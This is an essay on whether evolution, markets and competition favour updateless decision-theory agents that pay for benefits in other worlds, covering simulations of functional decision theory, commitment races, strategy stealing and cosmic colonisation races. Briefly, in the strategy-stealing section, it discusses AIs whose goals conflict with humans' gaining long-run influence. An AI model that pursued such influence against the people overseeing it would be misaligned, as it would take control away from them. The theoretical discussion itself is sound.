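In Okasha's example, an animal is foraging where there may be a snake (probability 1/3), a leopard (1/6) or no predator (1/2). If there is no predator, staying put is best and yields 10 offspring. If there is a snake, climbing a tree yields 4, fleeing yields 1 and staying put yields none. If there is a leopard, fleeing yields 2 and the other actions yield none. The animal gets a reliable signal of whether a predator is present, but not of which kind.

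| Policy | Action if safe | Action if unsafe | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | Stay put | Stay put | 5 |
| Avoid the worst result | Stay put | Flee | 5.67 |
| Update on the signal | Stay put | Climb | 6.33 |

Okasha proves that no policy has a higher expected payoff than choosing the best action given each signal. The animal needn't calculate probabilities, because a habit of climbing after an unsafe signal works just as well.

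The proof resembles the one for updateless agents in worlds without links. Okasha assumes that a payoff depends only on the state of nature and the action taken, so the total splits into a separate sum for each signal. The total would no longer split this way if predators could tell how an animal would respond to them. Suppose predators come half as often to animals that would stand and fight, and that an animal that fights leaves no offspring. An animal that forages when safe and fights when unsafe then leaves 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 offspring on average, compared with 6.33 for the animal that climbs. Fighters therefore outbreed climbers, even though a fighter would do better to climb once a predator has arrived.

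Selection can therefore favour policies that an updateful agent would abandon after seeing the evidence. It favours roughly what an updateless agent would choose if its prior matched how often each situation arises in the actual world. When Omega makes many separate tosses, about half land heads, so selection favours agents that pay. But if there is only one toss and it lands tails, no agent receives the prize that would have justified paying, so the prize has no effect on which agents survive.

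Okasha adds that expected offspring is the right measure of success only if the population is large and its members' risks are independent. When all members face the same harsh winter, selection may favour organisms that act as if bad years were more common than they are, because an extra survivor in a bad year makes up a larger share of the next generation than an extra survivor in a good one. Alan Grafen and Philip Curry suggested measuring each organism's share of the population's offspring instead of the number it produces. This measure restores the case for updating. But an animal would need to know how well the others were doing, and Okasha doubts that real animals can adjust their behaviour to this.

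Competition between fixed policies can also give different results from learning within a single agent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In its version of the two-box problem, a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it foresees that the learner will take only that box, and the other box always holds 5. Always taking one box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. But whatever the learner's policy, taking both boxes in a given round earns 5 more than taking only the closed one would. The paper proves that if such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy at all, it must settle on taking both boxes. In competition with learners that had settled this way, agents that always take one box would earn twice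 as much.

### When keeping a promise pays

An agent can also gain in its own world from being willing to pay for a benefit after receiving it. In the standard example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker stranded in the desert has no money, and a passing driver will take her to town only if he thinks she will pay him once they arrive. She can promise to pay, but nothing forces her to keep the promise.

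Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, sets the fare at $1,000, values being left in the desert at −$1,000,000, and supposes that the driver judges correctly 70% of the time. The expected results are then

Payer: 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700

Refuser: 0.7 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.3 × $0 = −$700,000.

With these stakes, paying is better if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. A CDT agent would refuse to pay once in town, because paying could no longer affect the rescue. In the desert it would want to sign a binding contract, but it may have no way to do so. Topper calls the payer's advantage "costless commitment" because the payer doesn't need a contract.

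In town, each payer is $1,000 poorer than each refuser. But about 700 of 1,000 payers who start in the desert reach town, compared with about 300 of 1,000 refusers. Selection favours the payers because their gain comes in the same world as their loss. When a single coin toss shared by all agents lands tails, those who give Omega $100 lose it in this world, and the matching gain comes only in the world where the coin landed heads.

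Topper's simulations test this advantage with functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. Like a UDT agent, an FDT agent treats others' predictions of it as depending on its decision. In one simulation, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Agents with high scores are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, and a few agents change type at random.

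The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect, as a CDT agent would. Before playing, each agent receives a signal that correctly identifies its opponent's type 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal identifies another FDT agent and otherwise defect. In the first generation, their average payoff is 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. FDT agents eventually dominate the population.

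These results depend on agents being able to read one another. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never find cooperation worthwhile, and they spread no faster than defectors. At about 65%, they begin to take over. They also take over when CDT agents initially outnumber them nine to one, but only because random changes of type slowly raise their numbers. Without these changes, the ratio stays near nine to one. FDT agents begin cooperating at about the point where the two groups are equal, so selection does little to increase their numbers until they are already common.

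Another simulation uses the problem with two transparent boxes. Topper sets the prizes at $1,000 and $10,000 and the predictor's accuracy at 99%. The FDT agent leaves the smaller prize behind when it sees both boxes full, and expects $9,910 a game. The CDT agent always takes everything it finds and expects $1,100. FDT takes over so quickly that, after 200 generations, it makes no difference if the population started with only CDT agents. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT came to dominate in three of six runs, and the predictor was right at least 69% of the time in all three.

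Topper's agents can't fake their signals. A defector that looked like an FDT agent 90% of the time would average 9.4 against real FDT agents, which average only 6.7 against each other. As such mimics spread, the FDT agents would trust the signal less and might stop cooperating. The only rivals tested are CDT agents and agents with fixed strategies, and all the benefits go to agents in the same world. The simulations show how a willingness to sacrifice can spread among agents that read one another fairly well, but they don't test sacrifices for other worlds.

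### Which investors markets keep

Economists have asked a similar question about investors. One old idea is that investors with false beliefs lose their money to those with accurate beliefs, until only the accurate investors affect prices. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) find that survival in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event, depends only on beliefs and discount factors, which measure how much people value future consumption relative to present consumption. Other things being equal, Bayesian learners whose priors don't rule out the truth have an advantage.

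An updateless investor can pass this test, because it bets like a Bayesian learner when its bets involve no links between worlds. But if it also gives money to other worlds, it saves less, just as an impatient investor does. It will gradually lose market share to an equally accurate rival that spends the same amount on itself and gives nothing away.

Better beliefs can offset this cost. Suppose two investors bet all their money on repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each divides the money between heads and tails according to its own beliefs. One knows the true probability, while the other thinks the coin is fair. After six heads and four tails, the accurate investor's wealth relative to the other's has grown by a factor of

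(0.6 / 0.5)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.5)⁴ ≈ 1.22.

If the accurate investor also gives away 1% of its wealth after each toss, the factor is still 1.11, and after 100 tosses in the same proportions it is about 2.7. A generous agent with accurate beliefs can therefore outgrow a selfish one with inaccurate beliefs. Only rivals that are nearly as accurate and less generous will outgrow it.

Blume and Easley also find that the market favors Bayesian learners with fewer unknown parameters to learn, provided their priors include the truth. An agent with a broad prior can therefore be at a disadvantage against a rival whose narrow prior happened to include the truth.

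These conclusions may fail in incomplete markets, where people can't trade on every event. Coury and a co-author show that traders with a range of beliefs may survive in such markets, including some whose beliefs never approach the truth. Even impatient traders with false beliefs can survive and affect prices. Real economies are incomplete, so recurring gifts to other worlds might not eliminate an investor as surely as the 1% calculation suggests. Blume and Easley show in a later paper that the conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient in complete markets too.

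### Do promises and payments to other worlds go together?

A LessWrong user applied the selection argument to deals between universes in *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* (2025), arguing that natural selection would eventually eliminate agents that spent even a small part of their resources on such deals. On this view, people who care about the happiness of other universes do so only because evolution gave them a broad moral concern that was useful in their own universe. Their ancestors never had the chance to waste resources on other universes, so natural selection never acted against caring about them.

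The post considers the reply that an agent could ask its partners to copy it, so that it might become extinct in its own universe but common elsewhere. The user answers that long-term selection depends on survival, and that an extinct agent can't keep its side of the bargain. The same limit can apply to repeated muggings. If an agent that sees tails goes bankrupt after 50 weekly payments, an accurate predictor will pay only 50 prizes on heads, however long the game could have continued.

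Another user, quetzal_rainbow, answered that selection works against the alternatives, because CDT agents can't cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and EDT agents won't pay the driver in Parfit's problem. Another commenter said that successful nations and companies already benefit from being open about how they make decisions, or from being bound by public rules, because people prefer to deal with those who keep promises. The user who began the discussion accepted that a successful decision theory might include some of this, but expected that agents using it still wouldn't trade with other universes.

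The disagreement then turned to how much of a trait selection would preserve. Quetzal_rainbow pointed out that we can send a spaceship past the point where it could ever affect us again and still care what happens to the people on board, even though this concern does nothing for our reproductive success. Quetzal_rainbow therefore expected most powerful agents to follow a general rule, without an exception for other universes.

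I think the spaceship example shows that such concern can arise, but not that it would survive if it regularly required large sacrifices. A driver who rescues hitchhikers needs to know whether they will pay him, and has no reason to prefer those who also make sacrifices for other universes. Agents that kept their promises to neighbours and ignored other universes would get the same rides while giving up less. They would eventually outnumber the others if this narrower rule appeared in the population and people found agents who followed it just as easy to trust. The general rule, which also covers other universes, might last if agents who followed it were easier to understand, or if nobody ever built the narrower kind.

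The user also described a thought experiment by Samuel Alexander about a one-way portal from Earth to Paradise. Many people might go through at first. But going through has the same effect on life on Earth as dying, so after enough generations the people who remained would fear the portal as they fear death, even if they could see Paradise on the other side. We could infer from their fear which people had left descendants on Earth, but not whether those who went through had made a mistake.

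Others in the exchange thought selection might stop once a civilization controlled its own development. Until then, agents also face rivals that benefit from predicting them.

### Commitment races

Suppose Alice now plays Chicken against another driver, Bob. The payoffs are the same as in her game against the predictor, and each driver gets 0 if both swerve. Each cell gives Alice's payoff first.

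| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alice drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Alice waits to see what Bob does and then chooses her best response, she will never crash, but Bob can exploit her, as the predictor could, by committing to drive straight. Alice could win instead by committing first, as long as Bob finds out and can still swerve.

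This creates a race to commit early. Alice has a reason to commit before she sees Bob's move, and perhaps even before she thinks carefully about him. If she works out that he has already committed, she will want to swerve, and if he could predict this, he had good reason to commit. An agent that decides before thinking avoids this weakness, but if both drivers do this, they crash and each gets −10.

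Soto argues that updateless agents may fall into this trap, because their priors may contain foolish beliefs about other drivers. Suppose Alice believes that only 5% of drivers have committed themselves to driving straight and that the rest will swerve if she commits. Committing is then worth

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45,

while waiting is worth about −0.05, since she loses 1 to each committed driver and gets 0 against the rest. She therefore commits. If 30% of drivers are actually committed, her average payoff is −2.3 instead of −0.3. Because her commitment tells her to ignore what other drivers do, learning the true figure won't make her swerve.

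Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. In his view, they learn by responding to new facts as their past selves would have wanted. Information could harm them only if someone deliberately punished them for learning, and he thought the punisher should also lose something by doing so. He argued that information can instead harm updateful agents, because it may lead them to break a policy that would have served them better.

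Soto agreed that an updateless agent can choose a policy of swerving if it sees that the other driver has committed. But he objected, as in his exchange with Demski, that an agent has no general rule for deciding in advance which facts are safe to respond to. Two agents with different priors can therefore choose policies that clash, even if both apply UDT perfectly and have excellent information by the time they meet.

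Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a player improves, but beating an exact copy of oneself doesn't, because the copy improves too. More intelligent agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take advantage of one another. Soto thought a further argument was needed to show that cooperation would win.

Another participant suggested that Alice should sometimes drive straight even when she knows that Bob has committed himself. If she does this with probability r, Bob's commitment is worth

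(1 − r) × 1 − r × 10 = 1 − 11r,

which falls below zero when r is greater than 1/11. Bob would then do better to agree that both should swerve. At r = 1/11, Alice's average payoff against a driver who is already committed falls from −1 to about −1.82. She accepts this loss in order to discourage drivers who can foresee her policy. Soto questioned whether other agents would share her idea of a fair result, since they might punish her for insisting on it.

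Soto suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average than updateful ones in complicated environments. He compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximize expected wealth by betting everything whenever the odds are good, and who usually go bankrupt before more cautious gamblers do. But he recognizes that updateful agents could lose most of their resources to others who exploit their willingness to give way, and he doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

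With the payoffs above, competition needn't eliminate either type of driver. Suppose a fraction c of drivers are committed to going straight, and the rest swerve whomever they meet. The committed drivers average 1 − 11c and the others average −c, so both types do equally well when c = 0.1. The committed drivers' share grows when it is below 0.1 and shrinks when it is above. At c = 0.1, one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash and both types average −0.1, whereas everyone would get 0 if nobody committed.

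## Can accumulated power protect agents that pay?

An agent that gives 1% of its wealth to other worlds each year loses ground to rivals that give nothing, but it might have enough wealth for this not to matter. It could start with a large lead, put off paying until its rivals are gone, or end the competition before its share of total wealth gets too small.

### Living off an early lead

A disposition to pay can make an agent richer in its own world, as it does for the hitchhiker whom drivers trust. An agent that gives away 1% of its wealth each year can keep pace with rivals that grow by 5% a year if trust adds slightly more than one percentage point to its own growth.

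Suppose trust raises the agent's annual growth from 5% to 7% before its payments to other worlds. After 50 years it is about 1.55 times as rich as a rival that started with the same wealth. The rivals then learn to keep their promises to neighbours and also grow by 7%, but still send nothing to other worlds. The agent loses its lead within about 44 years. A thousand years after the rivals start keeping their promises, it has about 0.007% as much wealth as each of them.

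A much bigger lead lasts only somewhat longer. If an agent steadily loses 1% of its wealth relative to its rivals each year, each tenfold increase in its lead adds about 229 years before they catch up. An agent a million times richer than its rivals would therefore be level with them after about 1,375 years.

The agent does better if it owes a fixed sum instead of a share of its wealth, because an early lead can then cover the payments permanently. The mugger who returns every week over the same coin toss takes $5,200 a year. An agent that earns 5% on its savings can set aside $104,000 and pay him out of the interest. If it started with $1 million, it has $896,000 left to invest, and it stays at about 90% of the wealth of a rival that refused to pay.

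Gifts to distant agents are more likely to grow with the giver's wealth. If an agent weighs others' values equally with its own, as Oesterheld recommends, it gives twice as much when it has twice as much. But if its wealth would otherwise grow by 5% a year and it gives away 1%, it still gets almost 4% richer each year. It could last indefinitely in a growing economy, though with a shrinking share, if its much richer rivals respected its property and didn't outbid it for something it needed to survive.

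### Copying the rivals instead

If rivals can copy a payer's useful habits, the payer can also copy theirs. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, made a similar point about humans competing with AIs whose goals conflict with theirs. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is power and resources that they could later use for whatever they wanted.

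A payer that applies this idea would save and invest exactly as its most selfish rivals do, and make its payments later. Suppose it gives away nothing for 1,000 years and then gives away 10% of its wealth. It ends with 90% of a rival's wealth, whereas an agent that gave away 1% of its wealth every year would end with about 0.004% of the rival's. Waiting also lets it give far more. If both agents start with $1 and earn 2% a year on their investments, the one that waits gives about $40 million, while the one that gives annually hands over less than $20,000 in the whole period.

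The same reasoning applies to the settlement of space. Two neighbouring civilizations might begin to spread at the same time through an otherwise empty universe. One wants to fill it with happy people, and the other wants only to expand as fast as it can. The first can also expand at nearly full speed, and start creating happy people once its probes have arrived at the farthest galaxies they can reach.

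In the meantime, its probes have to carry instructions about what to do at the end. A probe already needs a huge amount of data to navigate and to build copies of itself, so the extra instructions might add a billionth to that data and slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time a rival's probes had travelled 10 billion light-years, the civilization's probes would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference. An instruction to pay what the civilization owes to agents in other universes would weigh no more than an instruction to make people happy.

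If the accessible universe had no edge, even this tiny handicap would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch, so the race must end.

### How much would be left?

An agent that waits may find that competition has used up most of the resources it planned to give away. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) studied colonists spreading from star to star when nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars. If an extra rocket might claim another star, each colonist has a reason to put more resources into rockets, although all of them would have more if they agreed not to.

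Wei Dai offers a simple model of this in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it spends. If A spends a and B spends b, A finishes with

0.5 − a + a / (a + b).

When both players spend 0.25 of a galaxy, neither can gain by changing its own spending. They split the second galaxy evenly, and each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy. If both had spent almost nothing, each would have had a whole one. The waste grows with the number of players. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, each spends nine-tenths of its holding.

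A payer that intends to give away a tenth of its final holding wants that holding to be as large as possible, so it spends as much on the contest as its rivals do and finishes level with them. The contest leaves less for everyone, including the agents the payer wants to help.

Ryan Greenblatt replied, without much confidence, that a civilization could probably launch an enormous number of probes at almost top speed for a tiny fraction of its resources, so burning more would gain it little. Another participant added that beyond some point, going slightly faster gives no real advantage, especially since turning matter into fuel takes time. Dai accepted the point about speed but thought players could still gain by sending more ships, including warships.

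The answer may depend on how far a probe can travel before it has to stop. *Space races* cites an earlier design in which a civilization uses a small fraction of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Hanson's colonists instead make short hops and can burn what they find at each stop. If long journeys are possible, an agent that pays can wait, and most of the universe will still be there when it has finished.

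### What a payer can't copy

Dai mainly objects that strategy stealing works only if one side's loss is always the other's gain. In his example, A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and both losing at 0. A values a victory by B at 2, but B values a victory by A at 0.

A moves first. It can surrender, pass the turn to B, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same options, and if B passes too, each has a 50% chance of winning. B would press, because the expected value of pressing is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 1.5 for passing. A therefore faces these choices.

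| A's choice | Expected value to A | Expected value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pass, after which B presses | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Surrender | 2 | 3 |

A surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk. The two players have the same options, but A can't profitably copy B's willingness to risk disaster, because A would be risking something it partly likes. A payer may be in A's position if it cares about what becomes of its rivals, or thinks they would do some good with the resources.

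A does better if each player can foresee the other's policy. A could then pass if B plans to pass, and press otherwise. B would get 1.5 by passing and nothing by planning to press, so it should plan to pass. A then expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. However, this works only if B sticks to its plan when its turn comes and pressing looks better. B could also try to commit to pressing before A settles on a policy, and the two would then be in a commitment race.

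Another exception Christiano discusses is that people who care less than an AI does about the distant future will save less, which gives the AI a larger share of later influence. He regards this as a one-time advantage that leaves the rest of the argument intact. Dai replied that even one such advantage could lose us much of the universe's potential value. He also doubted that people could copy strategies too subtle for them to understand.

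A payer can be fully patient and still fall behind in the way Christiano describes. If it owes something now, it has to spend while its rivals save, so it ends up with a smaller share, just as an impatient person does.

### Which payments can wait?

An agent can't put off paying the weekly mugger, because each week's prize depends on that week's payment. An offer to pay in a thousand years counts as a refusal. The mugger might agree to a loan, but if he charged the same 5% that the agent earns on its investments, the debt would grow as fast as the savings and the agent would gain nothing from the delay.

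Waiting saves a payer this much only if the recipient accepts less than the deferred payments plus interest. If an agent owed 1% of its net wealth each year, with interest at the rate its wealth grew, then after 1,000 years it would owe more than 99.99% of everything it had. In the earlier comparison, it paid 10% and owed nothing more.

Distant agents might be happy with these terms, since they can never collect the money or reinvest it. If they want as many paintings or happy lives as possible to exist, no matter when, they should prefer $40 million worth at the end to $20,000 worth spread over the centuries. But if they want less suffering, the late payment can't help creatures near the payer that are suffering now, because those creatures will be long dead by then.

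Some kinds of cooperation can't wait. A strong civilization that has agreed to spare weaker ones must spare them when it meets them, because it can't destroy a neighbour for its resources and make up for this later. The same is true of a norm against entering others' territory without consent. Deferral is therefore most useful when cooperating means giving something away, and least useful when it mainly means giving up a chance to take something. The agent can put off much of its modelling of distant agents, but it must learn enough early on to avoid ruining what they care about.

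### When the time comes to pay

Suppose the agent has waited 1,000 years and its rivals are gone. Its actions now won't affect whether the benefits it hoped for arrived. An updateful agent that follows CDT will therefore keep the 10%, however sincerely it planned to pay, while an updateless agent will pay because it still judges the policy from the prior.

An updateful EDT agent may also pay, if its choice is still evidence about what distant agents do. Forethought, a research organisation, describes such a case in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). Suppose a dictator who owns the whole world values a copy of itself a thousand times as much as a unit of some good that nearly everyone wants a little, such as flourishing societies. If the dictator considers only what its choice causes, it spends its resources on copies. But if it thinks that a million other agents are each one percentage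 point more likely to provide a unit of the shared good when it does, then giving up one copy yields 10,000 expected units of that good, which it values ten times as much as the copy.

The calculation assumes that few of those million agents want copies of the same dictator, and the writers disagree about how large the benefit would be.

If an updateful ruler spares the weak only in the hope that stronger agents will spare it, it has no reason to continue once it knows that it is the strongest, but dominating one planet, or even one galaxy, wouldn't show that there is no stronger agent elsewhere.

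### Can anyone end the race?

A payer doesn't have to wait until the stars run out if somebody ends the competition sooner. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that unguided evolution might eventually replace the forms of life we value with ones that are only good at reproducing, and that preventing this might require a single power, or singleton, in control of the whole process. *What is a Singleton?* describes several ways one could arise. It could be, for example, a machine so powerful that nobody can threaten it or frustrate its plans, or a whole population whose members have come to share the same values.

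A moral code could also protect payers if its followers favoured one another, because the code would then enforce itself. Payers lost their early lead to rivals who profited from keeping promises to neighbours while ignoring other worlds. Those rivals would lose that advantage, because followers of the code would prefer to deal with agents that kept their promises and also took other worlds into account. If this preference were worth just over 1% a year, it would cover the payments.

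But each follower of the code would have to turn down good partners merely because they sent nothing to other universes. Followers that secretly dealt with those partners would grow faster, unless the code punished that too. A follower that put off paying for 1,000 years would also look just like an agent that never meant to pay, so it couldn't easily get both the reward for visible payments and the savings from deferring them.

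Several powers could also agree to stop competing without sharing a code. Forethought favours spreading power widely, as long as the holders can tax themselves for things they all value a little. In its example, $100 trillion belongs either to one person or to 10 billion people in equal shares. The single owner spends nothing on the shared good, and neither do the 10 billion if each acts alone. If they coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on it. Voluntary agreements are harder to sustain, because each person still wants the others to pay. With advanced technology, someone might even alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, and then claim to owe nothing.

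The arrangement has to last. Suppose an institution has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of dropping its promise to pay. After 1,000 years, the promise has about a 37% chance of surviving, so a planned gift of 10% is worth only 3.7% in expectation. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could greatly reduce this risk. An institution's goals can be stored digitally as exact copies, with any errors corrected, and AI systems that faithfully pursued those goals could keep the institution going for millions of years or longer.

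### The frontier

Hanson thinks even a strong central power may lose control of its colonists once they get far enough away. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes a wave of settlement that has been moving outwards for hundreds of thousands of years. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and is available to nearly everyone, and that nothing travels faster than light. Colonists who choose a slower strategy fall behind, so those at the edge of the wave spend almost everything on growth and speed.

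The region around Earth can overtake disobedient colonists with better ships only while it is still growing richer and inventing new technology. The farther ahead colonists get, the harder it is to threaten or reward them. In a mailing-list exchange with Dai ten years earlier, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists grow roughly exponentially with their lead. An agreement to slow down would therefore have to hold from the start, with colonists in each area policing one another.

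Hanson accepts that a central government could control the pace if, for a million years, every colonist worked to keep its neighbours and descendants from changing. He thinks we shouldn't take that for granted, since people today coordinate far more than other creatures but still have no strong world government. He claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants.

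A payer that gives something away at every stop would fall behind in this race, but one that defers payment behaves just like the colonists around it. The race therefore neither removes its intention to pay nor preserves it, because colonists that have lost the intention travel just as fast. Selection maintains the deferring agent's speed, but the agent has to rely on accurate copying to preserve its intention to pay.

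Hanson's assumptions also allow payers to survive behind the frontier. He supposes that a moderately developed colony can usually defend itself with fewer resources than an invader would need to take it, though long-range weapons might still destroy it. A payer could settle in such a colony and keep paying from whatever resources the colonization wave had left there, but it would have no influence at the frontier.

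Most of this work is about what agents value rather than how they make decisions, and recent writing has done little to change that. In Forethought's essay, a dictator's generosity depends on its decision theory, but the essay doesn't cover which decision theory is most likely to produce a dictator. The 2025 LessWrong discussion of trade between universes was mostly about natural selection, with little on what agents could do with accumulated wealth. Nobody seems to have modelled a population in which updateless agents can defer their payments and updateful rivals can copy everything else they do.

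### What survival would prove

If payers ended up in control of a galaxy, that would not show that their decision theory was right, because an early lead, deferred payment and the end of competition would protect a foolish payer just as well. For example, an agent whose prior gave a lot of weight to worlds with demanding lizards could invest for a thousand years, outlast its rivals and then burn a tenth of its wealth to please the lizards.

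The visitor could learn something about the survivors' world from their success. If they became rich because others trusted them to pay, then others in that world were good at telling who would. If they became rich because a single coin landed heads, then Omega rewarded the policy of paying on tails. Neither fact shows that an agent in the tails world should have handed over its money. The poverty of payers in that world wouldn't show that they were wrong to pay either, since both sides had predicted it.

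Ending the competition may even protect an agent's mistakes. An investor who misjudges how often coins land heads loses money to one who judges better, but a ruler without rivals can keep making the same mistake. If that ruler is updateless and unwilling to reconsider its prior, evidence that distinguishes its world from the linked ones won't correct the mistake either.
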